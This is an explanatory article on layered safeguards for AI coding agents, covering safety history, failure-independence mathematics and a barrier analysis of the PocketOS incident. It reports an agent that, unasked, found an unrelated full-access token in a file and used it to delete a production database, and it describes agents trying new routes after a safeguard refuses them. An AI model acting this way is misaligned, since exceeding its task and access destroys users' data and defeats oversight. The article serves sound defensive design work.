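# Defence in depth for autonomous coding agents: independent safeguards and recovery

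## What defence in depth means and where it came from

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several safeguards between a fault and the harm it could do, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. A safeguard is any measure that can stop a harmful event or reduce its damage, and engineers call safeguards "layers" when several protect against the same event. The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military, and nuclear engineers adopted it decades before computer security specialists did. The practice is now relevant to coding agents, which are language models that use tools to edit files, run commands and call online services over many steps.

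Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete old test data, and the agent issues a command that would delete the live database that holds customers' orders. Four safeguards are in place to prevent the orders from being permanently lost.

1. The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. The live database's address is not on the permitted list.
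2. If someone has added the address to the list, the program around the model still shows the command to the developer and waits for a yes.
3. If the developer says yes, the firm that hosts the database marks the data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for seven days (delayed deletion), and it emails the owner.
4. If nobody reads the email within the week, a backup from the night before the deletion still exists in a separate account.

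The example is invented, though not far from real events such as a coding agent's deletion of data at the company PocketOS.

The sandbox and the developer's approval are preventive controls, which stop a harmful action before it takes effect. The email is a detective control, which reports the action so that someone or something can respond. Delayed deletion and the backup are recovery controls, which restore the earlier state afterwards. The email and the seven-day deletion delay count here as one safeguard because the email restores nothing and the delay doesn't help an owner who learns of the deletion on the eighth day.

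The number of layers depends on the harm. The company has four layers against permanent loss but only two against an hour in which customers cannot place orders, because the recovery controls act only after the outage has started. A recovery control has a recovery point, which is how much recent data a restore may lose, and a recovery time, which is how long the restore may take. With a nightly backup, the company could lose almost a full day of orders.

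A safeguard holds if, when it is needed, the harmful action does not take effect or the earlier state is restored. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it fails to stop. Some safeguards hold only if the model follows them. An instruction not to touch the live database may work nearly always, but it depends on the model's choice of actions, which is what went wrong in the example. Enforcement is a limit that software or hardware outside the model imposes regardless of what the model chooses to do. The sandbox's address list is enforcement, though it can still fail if someone writes it badly.

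Counting safeguards is also misleading if they share a weakness. Suppose the password for the backup account sits in a file that the agent can read. One mistaken clean-up could then remove both the database and its backups. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more safeguards fail for the same reason.

### How a coding agent acts

The model in a coding agent produces text. Everything that reaches a disk or a network passes through an ordinary program that surrounds the model. The program sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may include a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command to run. The program checks this request against any rules it has and runs it. It then adds the output or error message to the text so far and sends everything back to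 the model, which proposes the next action. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns an answer that contains no tool request.

The agent proposes each action before it happens, so the surrounding program can refuse it. The program can apply fixed rules, use a classifier (a model that judges whether to allow the proposed action), or ask a person. But answering many permission requests makes people less attentive, a problem known as approval fatigue.

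However, a check at this point examines the command and may not detect its effects. A request to run a script looks the same whether the script prints a date or erases a disk, and only a later safeguard, placed where the effects occur, can distinguish the two.

For online services, that later safeguard usually depends on tokens. A token is a secret string that gives its holder a set of permissions on a service, called its scope. The service checks the token, not who typed the command or why. The scope therefore largely determines the blast radius, which is the most damage that one failure or misused permission could do. An agent can do little harm with a token for reading test data, but a token that can delete every database in the account puts all of them at risk.

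| Point in the loop | Safeguards that can act there | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model proposes an action | Instructions; keeping tokens out of files that the agent can read | Preventive (instructions alone are not enforcement) |
| Between proposal and execution | Fixed rules, a classifier, a person's approval | Preventive |
| While the command runs | Sandbox; limited permissions for the account that runs it | Preventive |
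| At the online service | Token scope, a second confirmation; delayed deletion | Preventive; recovery |
| When the result returns | Logs and alerts; filters on text that goes back to the model | Detective; preventive |
| After the harm | Earlier versions of files, backups | Recovery |

### From trenches to reactors

Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the military idea to the First World War in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. The French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy could not break through a front in one push. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the same agency, place the origin "early in history" and describe the purpose as delay, which gives an army time to bring up reserves. A deletion command may finish in seconds,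 before anyone can respond, so a database's safeguards have to add the delay, as the seven-day hold does.

The builders of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the military phrase "lines of defense". Wellock lists trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power among them. The final line was a "last ditch" device, a backup to the backup shutdown system, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

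From early on, reactor safety combined preventing accidents with limiting their damage. Drouin and colleagues found the earliest statement of this approach in a March 1956 letter to a member of Congress from Willard Libby, acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Libby wanted designers to recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, make them acceptably unlikely, and protect the public by containment and isolation if one happened. A 1957 commission report named two of the lines of defence, the reactor vessel and the container around it.

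Neither text uses the term "defence in depth". According to the NRC's historian, its first use "appears to have been in 1958", for the safety design of plutonium extraction at Hanford. The historian says it took hold after Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. Seaborg wrote about both safeguards against a serious accident and containing whatever the accident released.

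The experts never settled how to weigh these parts. An internal study group told the commission in 1969 that the greatest emphasis belonged on the first line, a plant that runs reliably. Ten years later, a plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown. According to Drouin and colleagues, the task force that drew lessons from the accident wrote that any level of prevention has limited effectiveness. Among its reasons were unforeseen interactions between systems and operators, and "undetected common modes of failure", which is the common-cause problem again.

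The NRC's current glossary describes defence in depth as layers that are both independent and redundant, so that safety does not depend on any single layer, "no matter how robust". Drouin and colleagues explain redundancy with a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one very good engine. Using different types of engine reduces the risk further, because identical engines can all fail from one cause, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank.

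### Who brought the term to computing

Alberts (1996), in *Defensive Information Warfare*, a book from the US National Defense University, proposed a "Defense-in-Depth" strategy for information systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-making, is commonly given the credit. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, wrote that the NSA "first applied the long-standing military strategy to network security", but the published record does not support this. The NSA's own undated paper, *Defense in Depth*, cites a glossary of September 2000, so the surviving text is no older than that. The US military's Joint Staff also issued a brochure on the subject in 2000. Hale (2018), in *Security in Depth*, credits the US military in general, which fits these dates better. Someone at the NSA may have used the phrase earlier in unpublished papers, but the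 agency did not coin it, since Hanford's engineers were using it in 1958.

Information-security writers added the idea that layers can help defenders focus their monitoring. Alberts wanted three successively stronger lines of defence. Basic defences would handle the mass of everyday attacks, and because only skilled and persistent attackers would get past them, defenders could concentrate their monitoring on a much smaller group. A coding agent's safeguards can work in the same way. If fixed rules handle the routine cases, a person has fewer requests to read and can give each one more attention.

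The Joint Staff built its brochure around a comparison with the medieval castle, with its ditches, rings of walls and towers. It warned that repeating one method on successive barriers "may not be effective against a variety of attack methods", and said that the strengths of one safeguard should cover the weaknesses of another. For example, Hale says a company can scan each email for malicious software at the mail service, at the firewall and on the user's machine, and should buy the scanners from different vendors because their lists of known threats have gaps at different times.

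Recovery was one of the aims given at the start of the brochure, which promised layered defences to "deter, defeat, and recover from a wide range of threats". The Joint Staff called it "vital" to back up critical files regularly and to be able to restart from the last software configuration and data known to be good. Its list of threats also included insiders who do damage through carelessness or ignorance rather than malice. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database is more like these insiders than like a hacker, because it already has legitimate access and defences that keep outsiders out won't stop it.

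The NSA organised much the same material under the verbs protect, detect and react. Organisations should expect attacks to succeed sometimes, so they need tools and procedures to notice an attack and recover from it. The agency also asked that each mechanism present a "unique" obstacle and include detection as well as protection. A sandbox that blocks a connection without reporting it would provide protection but not detection.

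### Two keys and the smallest set of permissions

Computer scientists worked out much of the reasoning behind defence in depth before they used the phrase. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. For example, a coding agent whose job is to read test data should have a token that only lets it read test data. Least privilege limits the damage each mistake can do, although it does not make mistakes rarer.

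Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to unlock a mechanism. This is more robust than requiring one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Once the keys are separated, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the mechanism, in the 1975 wording that Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to R. Needham, who made it in 1973. For the live database, the agent's token might allow it to request a deletion, while a colleague's login on another machine is needed to confirm it. This helps only if the two credentials are kept apart. If both sit in one folder that the agent can read, the agent can confirm its own request.

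Two more of their eight principles bear on agents. Fail-safe defaults means that access is denied unless someone has granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use to leave only in an emergency. A sandbox follows this principle if it permits only a short list of addresses, but not if it blocks a list of known dangers, because that list will be incomplete. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of people sharing a computer, but the advice also applies to safeguards, because shared machinery can easily lead to common-cause failure.

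Two terms in the glossary of "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" apply to present-day agents. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. An agent's approval prompt is a prescript. A "principal" is the entity that receives authorisations, and is therefore the unit of accountability. An agent that works with its developer's token blurs that accountability, because if the agent deletes a database, the service will record the developer as having done it.

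### Reason's aligned holes

The psychologist James Reason drew the best-known picture of layered safeguards, which shows them as slices of Swiss cheese. Each barrier between a hazard and its victim has holes that open and close, and harm follows when holes in all the barriers line up. *Patient safety in dentistry* dates the model to 1990, but Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, says it developed over about ten years and several versions, with direct influence from Reason's colleague John Wreathall.

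According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Reason sorted the holes into two kinds. Active failures are the errors and violations of people doing the work. Latent failures are flaws that managers and designers left in place earlier. In the database example, the active failures are the agent's command and the developer's hasty approval. The latent failures might be an address that somebody added to the sandbox's list in March for a quick test, and a backup job that stopped running in May without anyone noticing. Latent failures are the better target for improvement because they last for months and an engineer can find them without time pressure.

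The picture has a weakness that matters for agents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". On that assumption, how much another slice helps depends on whether its holes are independent of the others. But a coding agent can try again after a barrier stops it. When a safeguard refuses a command, the agent receives the refusal as text and may then propose a different route to the same result, such as another tool or a token it found in a neighbouring file. Even without malice, an agent that keeps trying to finish its task will test one barrier after another, and it can find a gap that a single random error would have missed.

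## How much another safeguard reduces risk

The chance that two safeguards both miss the same harmful action depends on how the second performs on the actions that got past the first:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A failed)

Suppose a company tests a classifier and a sandbox separately on the same 1,000 harmful commands, and each misses 100, or 10%. If the company then runs the sandbox behind the classifier, the sandbox matters only for the 100 commands the classifier missed. If the sandbox misses 10 of those, the pair misses 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If it misses 60, the pair misses 6%. Both outcomes are consistent with a sandbox that misses 100 commands in total, so the separate miss rates don't determine the joint one. The joint rate could be anywhere from zero, if the two never miss the same command, to 10%, if they miss exactly the same ones.

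If safeguards A and B each fail 10% of the time, people often multiply the rates and conclude that both fail together 1% of the time. This is correct only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that B is just as likely to fail when A fails as when A works. But harmful commands that get past a classifier tend to look harmless, so a human reviewer may well approve them too. Measuring the combined failure rate requires testing the two safeguards together.

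### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s, nuclear safety engineers developed the beta-factor model, a simple way to allow for common-cause failure. It divides each safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every safeguard at once. Beta is the fraction of its failures in the second group.

If each safeguard misses 10% of harmful actions, and a tenth of those misses have a cause common to all the safeguards, then 1% of harmful actions get past every safeguard and each safeguard independently misses another 9%. Two safeguards together miss 1% + (9% × 9%), which is about 1.8%. Three miss 1% + (9% × 9% × 9%), which is about 1.1%.

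| Number of safeguards | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |

Extra safeguards can't reduce the risk below the shared 1%, because they only reduce the part of the risk that isn't shared. For example, if every safeguard reads its rules from one settings file, overwriting that file disables all of them, whether there are two or ten.

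In this example, the third safeguard is worth adding because it removes about 40% of the remaining risk. The fourth removes only about 6%, so after three safeguards it is better to reduce the causes of failure they share. Halving beta at that point would lower the joint miss rate from 1.07% to 0.59%.

A beta of one tenth is a common assumption for similar pieces of equipment in an industrial plant, but the safeguards around a coding agent may share much more. *Risk Analysis of Layered Solutions*, by Zage, Wells and Farnam, proposed giving the first layer full credit and each later layer less credit the more it depends on the earlier ones. It lists things that two layers may share, including the code library, supplier, administrator and operator. An agent's safeguards may also share the underlying language model.

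### Safeguards on the same path and on different paths

So far, the harmful action has had to get past every safeguard, so any one of them could stop it. This changes when the safeguards are on different paths to the same harm. Suppose the agent can delete the customers' orders either by running a command on the developer's machine, where the sandbox may block it, or by sending a request to the hosting firm's web service, where only the token's scope limits it. If either safeguard fails, the agent can delete the orders.

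If two routes lead to the same harm, each with one safeguard that independently misses 10% of attempts, an agent that tries both succeeds with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If there were only one route and both safeguards covered it, the agent would succeed 1% of the time. Adding a second independent safeguard to the first route reduces the total from 19% to 10.9%, and adding a third reduces it only to 10.1%, because the safeguard on the other route still misses 10%. Anyone adding a safeguard therefore needs to know which routes lead to the harm and which of them the safeguard covers.

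Adding copies of the same equipment can reduce the risk of one harm and increase the risk of another. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers rely on to find addresses. The service is meant to survive as long as one server works, so a fire at one site does little damage. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server has 13 times the work. But if an attacker can subvert the whole set by corrupting one server, each extra server gives them another way in. Three copies of a customer database protect it against deletion, but they also give an agent three places from which to leak it.

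### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence involved programs rather than safeguards. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

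In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (January 1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference books but were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different 200 for each program because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked every output against a program they had good reason to trust.

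Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. All 27 never failed together, so the failures were only partly shared, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every program fail.

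About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every time the second did. The students' backgrounds didn't explain the overlap, since all the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities.

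Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The study used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents made the same mistake of drawing the circle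 that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures and never had more than 419, as one would expect if nearly all of them failed on the same block of inputs. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share, so these groups' failures resemble the floor in the beta-factor example.

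*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and the failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allowed.

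Most of those models were small or already old by 2026, and writing a program is a different task from judging a command. But if the pattern carries over, a classifier that uses the agent's own model with a new prompt is likely to share many of the agent's mistakes. A different model would be better, but its mistakes would probably still be far from independent of the agent's.

### Why separate work leads to the same failures

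Eckhardt and Lee had an explanation before the experiment was published. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could have been given the job. For each possible input, some fraction of them would write a program that fails on it. This fraction measures how hard the input is. If p is its average over all inputs, then one randomly chosen program fails with probability p, and for two programs

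P(both fail) = p² + the variance of the difficulty.

The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programs written by people who never meet will still tend to fail together, because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% that multiplication gives. Neither coin affects the other, but the rate is higher because both are always tossed under the same condition.

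The difference can be much larger when a few inputs are very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the input difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

Harmful commands that a coding agent runs from inside scripts may be hard to catch for any check that reads only the request. Suppose that 90% of harmful commands are plain and 10% are in scripts, and that a classifier misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of those in scripts. It misses 10% overall. A second classifier with the same miss rates would also miss 10% on its own, but the two together would miss 6.8%, and almost all of the missed commands would be in scripts.

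Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population and so find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Strigini apply a more general formula to security, in which the two safeguards can have different weaknesses. Their example is a pair of systems that watch a network for intruders:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B. It can be negative if A's hard cases are easy for B, and then the pair misses fewer attacks than it would if A and B failed independently. The table uses invented numbers to compare three possible partners for the classifier above, each of which misses 10% of attacks on average.

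| Partner for the classifier | Misses of plain commands | Misses of scripts | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar classifier | 2% | 82% | 6.8% |
| A sandbox, which doesn't read the command | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A trial run on a copy of the database, designed for scripts | 11% | 1% | 0.3% |

The three partners have the same average miss rate, but pairing with the similar classifier lets through more than twenty times as much as pairing with the trial run. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask people who test security tools to report results for each type of attack instead of a single average. They use "tailored diversity" to mean deliberately choosing complementary strengths, and distinguish it from merely keeping systems or teams apart, where the best one can hope for is independence.

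The breakdown by type also gives a cautious upper limit on the pair's miss rate. Within each type, the two safeguards together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. The classifier misses 2% of plain commands and the trial run misses 1% of scripts, so together they miss at most 1.9% overall, even if their failures within each type overlap completely. This limit doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently, but it does require accurate measurements for each type and a list of types that leaves out nothing important.

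### The DARPA layering experiment

There is much less experimental evidence on layers of security than on N-version programs. Around 2000, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a series of experiments on the subject. *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) reports that each experiment tested a carefully formulated hypothesis, and that in many of them a red team played the attackers.

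Johnson and Benzinger (2000), in *Layering Boundary Protections*, tested the hypothesis that adding layers carefully and systematically to a base system increases its protection against attack. They defined a mission and a security policy, built a system to support them, and designed the controller at the system's boundary as a series of layers. The results tended to confirm that the layers had a cumulative effect against attacks from outside, but attackers often had opportunities to bypass or avoid the layers.

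Johnson and Benzinger called their data "only a limited corroboration" of the hypothesis, which seems right. A cumulative effect means that each layer added something, but this would also be true of layers that share most of their failures. The result supports adding safeguards to an agent in general, but it doesn't measure how much the next one would help.

### When another safeguard adds risk

The calculations so far assume that a new safeguard, at worst, does nothing. The sociologist Charles Perrow disputed this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that safety devices add parts and connections that can interact in ways nobody planned. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where the builders added zirconium plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware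 in a footnote, warning that redundancy can reduce reliability because there are more components to fail.

A backup program may need a token that can read every database and delete old backups. If a coding agent can find that token, the backup program has increased the damage the agent could do.

The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004), where he asks whether hiring more guards makes nuclear sites safer. One of his concerns is that a new guard might be working with thieves. If the chance of this is one in a thousand for each guard, a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such guard.

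Sagan also argued that people who know about a backup may leave the work to it. Suppose a developer working alone misses 10% of harmful commands, and the company adds a classifier that misses 30%. If the developer then approves whatever the classifier passes, the pair misses 30%, so adding the classifier has tripled the risk.

His third concern is that people who feel safer take more risks. In the beta-factor example, a second safeguard reduces the miss rate from 10% to 1.8%. If the company responds by giving the agent five and a half times as much dangerous work, it will suffer as much harm as before.

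These objections are right about the direction of the effects, but neither author gives a general way to predict their size, and the objections don't apply equally to every safeguard. Narrowing a token's scope, for instance, adds no parts and removes some possible interactions. Sagan's book also has opponents in a group of Berkeley researchers around Todd La Porte. They found that people working on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control watched the same operations and caught each other's errors, so shared responsibility can work if an organisation trains for it. Sagan thought the nuclear record fitted Perrow's view better. I expect a developer with fifty approval requests a day to have more in common with the people in Sagan's cases than with a carrier's deck crew.

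### Counting only the safeguards that are independent

Process industries such as oil refining and chemicals address part of the problem with layer-of-protection analysis. Engineers take one possible accident at a time and estimate how often something will start it. They then multiply that frequency by the miss rate of each safeguard that meets three conditions. The safeguard must be able to stop the accident by itself, it must not depend on whatever started the accident or on another safeguard already counted, and an auditor must be able to check that it works. If an alarm and a shut-off valve rely on the same sensor, they count as one safeguard, and if that sensor's failure started the accident, neither counts.

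Applied to a coding agent, these rules can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent issues a command that would delete the live database twice a year, and the company lists five safeguards, each with an assumed miss rate of 10%:

- an instruction to the agent not to touch the live database
- a classifier that runs on a different model
- the developer's approval
- delayed deletion, with an email to the same developer
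- a backup whose password is in a file that the agent can read

The five safeguards count as only two, which gives a permanent loss about once in 50 years, rather than the once in 50,000 years that comes from multiplying all five. The instruction doesn't count because the accident starts with the agent failing to follow it, and the backup doesn't count because the agent can reach it. The approval and the delayed deletion count as one because the email about the deletion goes to the person who has just approved the command and probably still believes it was right.

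The company can also reduce the risk with two easy changes. If it moves the backup password out of the agent's reach and sends the email to a colleague, four safeguards count in the calculation, and the calculated rate of loss is once in 5,000 years.

That figure still assumes that the four fail independently. If they share a tenth of their failures, as in the beta-factor example, the loss occurs about once in 50 years, compared with once in 28 years for the original two. The repairs are worth making, but they reduce the risk far less than the multiplication suggests.

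Testing can't easily confirm the low joint failure rate calculated by assuming that safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption at extremely low failure rates. Testing is difficult even at much higher rates. To show with 95% confidence that four safeguards together miss no more than one harmful command in 10,000, a company would have to try about 30,000 realistic harmful commands and see every one stopped or reversed.

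## Tracing an incident to find which safeguards would have stopped it

After an incident, a company can use what safety engineers call barrier analysis to work out which safeguards would have made a difference. The analyst lists the events in order, names the safeguard that could have acted at each one, and asks what would have happened if it had worked. This counterfactual test should continue past the point where the safeguard blocks something, because a coding agent may then try another route.

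The deletion of a live database at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 is a good case to practise on because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts of it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when the data still seemed to be lost. The host, Railway, published *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, after it had recovered the data. The agent that deleted the database was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

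### The events in order

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system on which PocketOS tried out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail was wrong. Keeping staging separate from production, the live system, should have confined any mistake to staging.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a disk that Railway attaches to a database or other program. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Written instructions could have acted here.
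3. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. The token would have been out of reach if PocketOS had stored it elsewhere.
4. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. A narrower scope could have made it useless for deleting a volume.
5. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the host instructions. A person's approval could have stopped the request on the developer's machine or at Railway.
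6. Railway deleted the volume immediately. If someone had deleted it through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts, it would have stayed recoverable for 48 hours.
7. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. A recent backup in a separate place would have survived.

The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The two accounts agree on the token, the request and the immediate deletion. The agent's reasons are less certain, because much of the reporting on them comes from the agent's own explanation.

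### What happened to the data

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

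Railway recovered the data, although many early reports described the loss as final. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary. Crane announced the recovery in a message of 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduced in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back. Both statements come from the companies involved, but Crane had already contacted lawyers and had little reason to overstate the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work.

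How the data survived is less clear. Crane had concluded that the backups were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion request also deleted the records of the backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, for events such as a fire or hardware failure. He doesn't say outright which copy was used to restore PocketOS, but the agent had not destroyed that copy with its token.

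PocketOS could not have relied on Railway's off-site copies in advance. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used the same API request to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention any off-site copy. The copies would not have counted in a layer-of-protection analysis, because customers could neither inspect them nor start a restore. They still appear to be the most likely reason that PocketOS got its data back.

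### Supposing that each safeguard had held

Crane says that PocketOS already had two sets of written instructions in force, Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules, and that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". They are better counted as one safeguard, since the same model read both and each works only if the model follows it. The rule that the agent later quoted was also too narrow. It banned destructive git commands, which affect the history of a code project, but didn't mention volumes. A broader rule might have worked, but it would still have depended on the model following it.

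Storing the token out of the agent's reach would have stopped this request, but it might not have stopped the next one, because a developer's machine often holds several credentials. In a forum thread started by seanbnu, *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, another user explained that Railway's command-line program, when it runs inside Cursor, often picks up a token from the machine's settings without anyone specifying it.

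The two accounts conflict most over token scope. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token by environment or operation, so every token had full control. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation page *Public API* describes account tokens, workspace tokens for a team, and project tokens, which work in only one environment of one project. This supports Abdelwahab on environments. A project token for staging could not have deleted a production volume.

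However, PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, and probably none of these types would have been safe for that job. 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can delete volumes in their own environment, so a project token for production would have allowed the same deletion. The user who answered seanbnu also said that project tokens can't attach custom domains. That user wasn't a Railway employee and may have been wrong, but if the answer is correct, the job required one of the broader tokens. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and the documentation doesn't list one.

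Railway did have a finer check for OAuth tokens, a different kind of credential. An outside application receives an OAuth token when a user grants it access, and the token carries only the permissions that the user approved. In brezzy1337's thread, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee explained that an OAuth token needs an administrator's permission to delete a service, while a personal API token skips that check.

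Separate environments also existed, and Abdelwahab describes them as keeping an action in one from reaching another. An account-wide token removes that protection because it works in every environment, so the environments and the token were not independent safeguards. PocketOS could have put production in a separate Railway account, but this would have helped only if the agent also couldn't reach that account's token.

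Approval is harder to assess, because Crane doesn't say whether Cursor showed anyone the command before running it. If it had, the developer would have seen a request to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that the volume was in production. A developer who hadn't asked for a deletion might well have refused. But if the agent had described it as a staging volume, the developer might have agreed. antjanlaban knew that the command would delete a volume and still chose the wrong one, although Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) claims that "a human hesitates before a bad command".

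A confirmation required by Railway would have covered requests from every program, including those that Cursor never displayed. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as those sent by text message or email. If the API had required only a second request containing the volume's name, the agent could have looked up the name and sent it.

With delayed deletion, the deletion would still have taken the database offline, but the data would have been kept. Railway would have emailed the customer a restore link, as it already did for dashboard deletions. Crane noticed the problem within ten minutes, so the outage would probably have lasted minutes or hours instead of a weekend. Customers do have to follow the right procedure to restore their data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, an anonymous customer tried to attach a deleted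 volume to a running service and couldn't get the data back.

Delayed deletion doesn't cover an agent that has the database's password and deletes the data, but not the volume, with a command in SQL, the language that databases use. People can make the same mistake. After the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a business's production data had been lost to an accidental command of this kind. The customer didn't say that an agent was involved, and asked for the same off-site recovery that PocketOS had received. The accepted answer was that Railway could restore a deleted volume but couldn't reverse a command inside a working database unless the customer had made backups. docrocket-mad, who was trying to rebuild the data from the database's own log, replied that Railway's post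 about PocketOS had arguably led customers to think they had more protection than they did.

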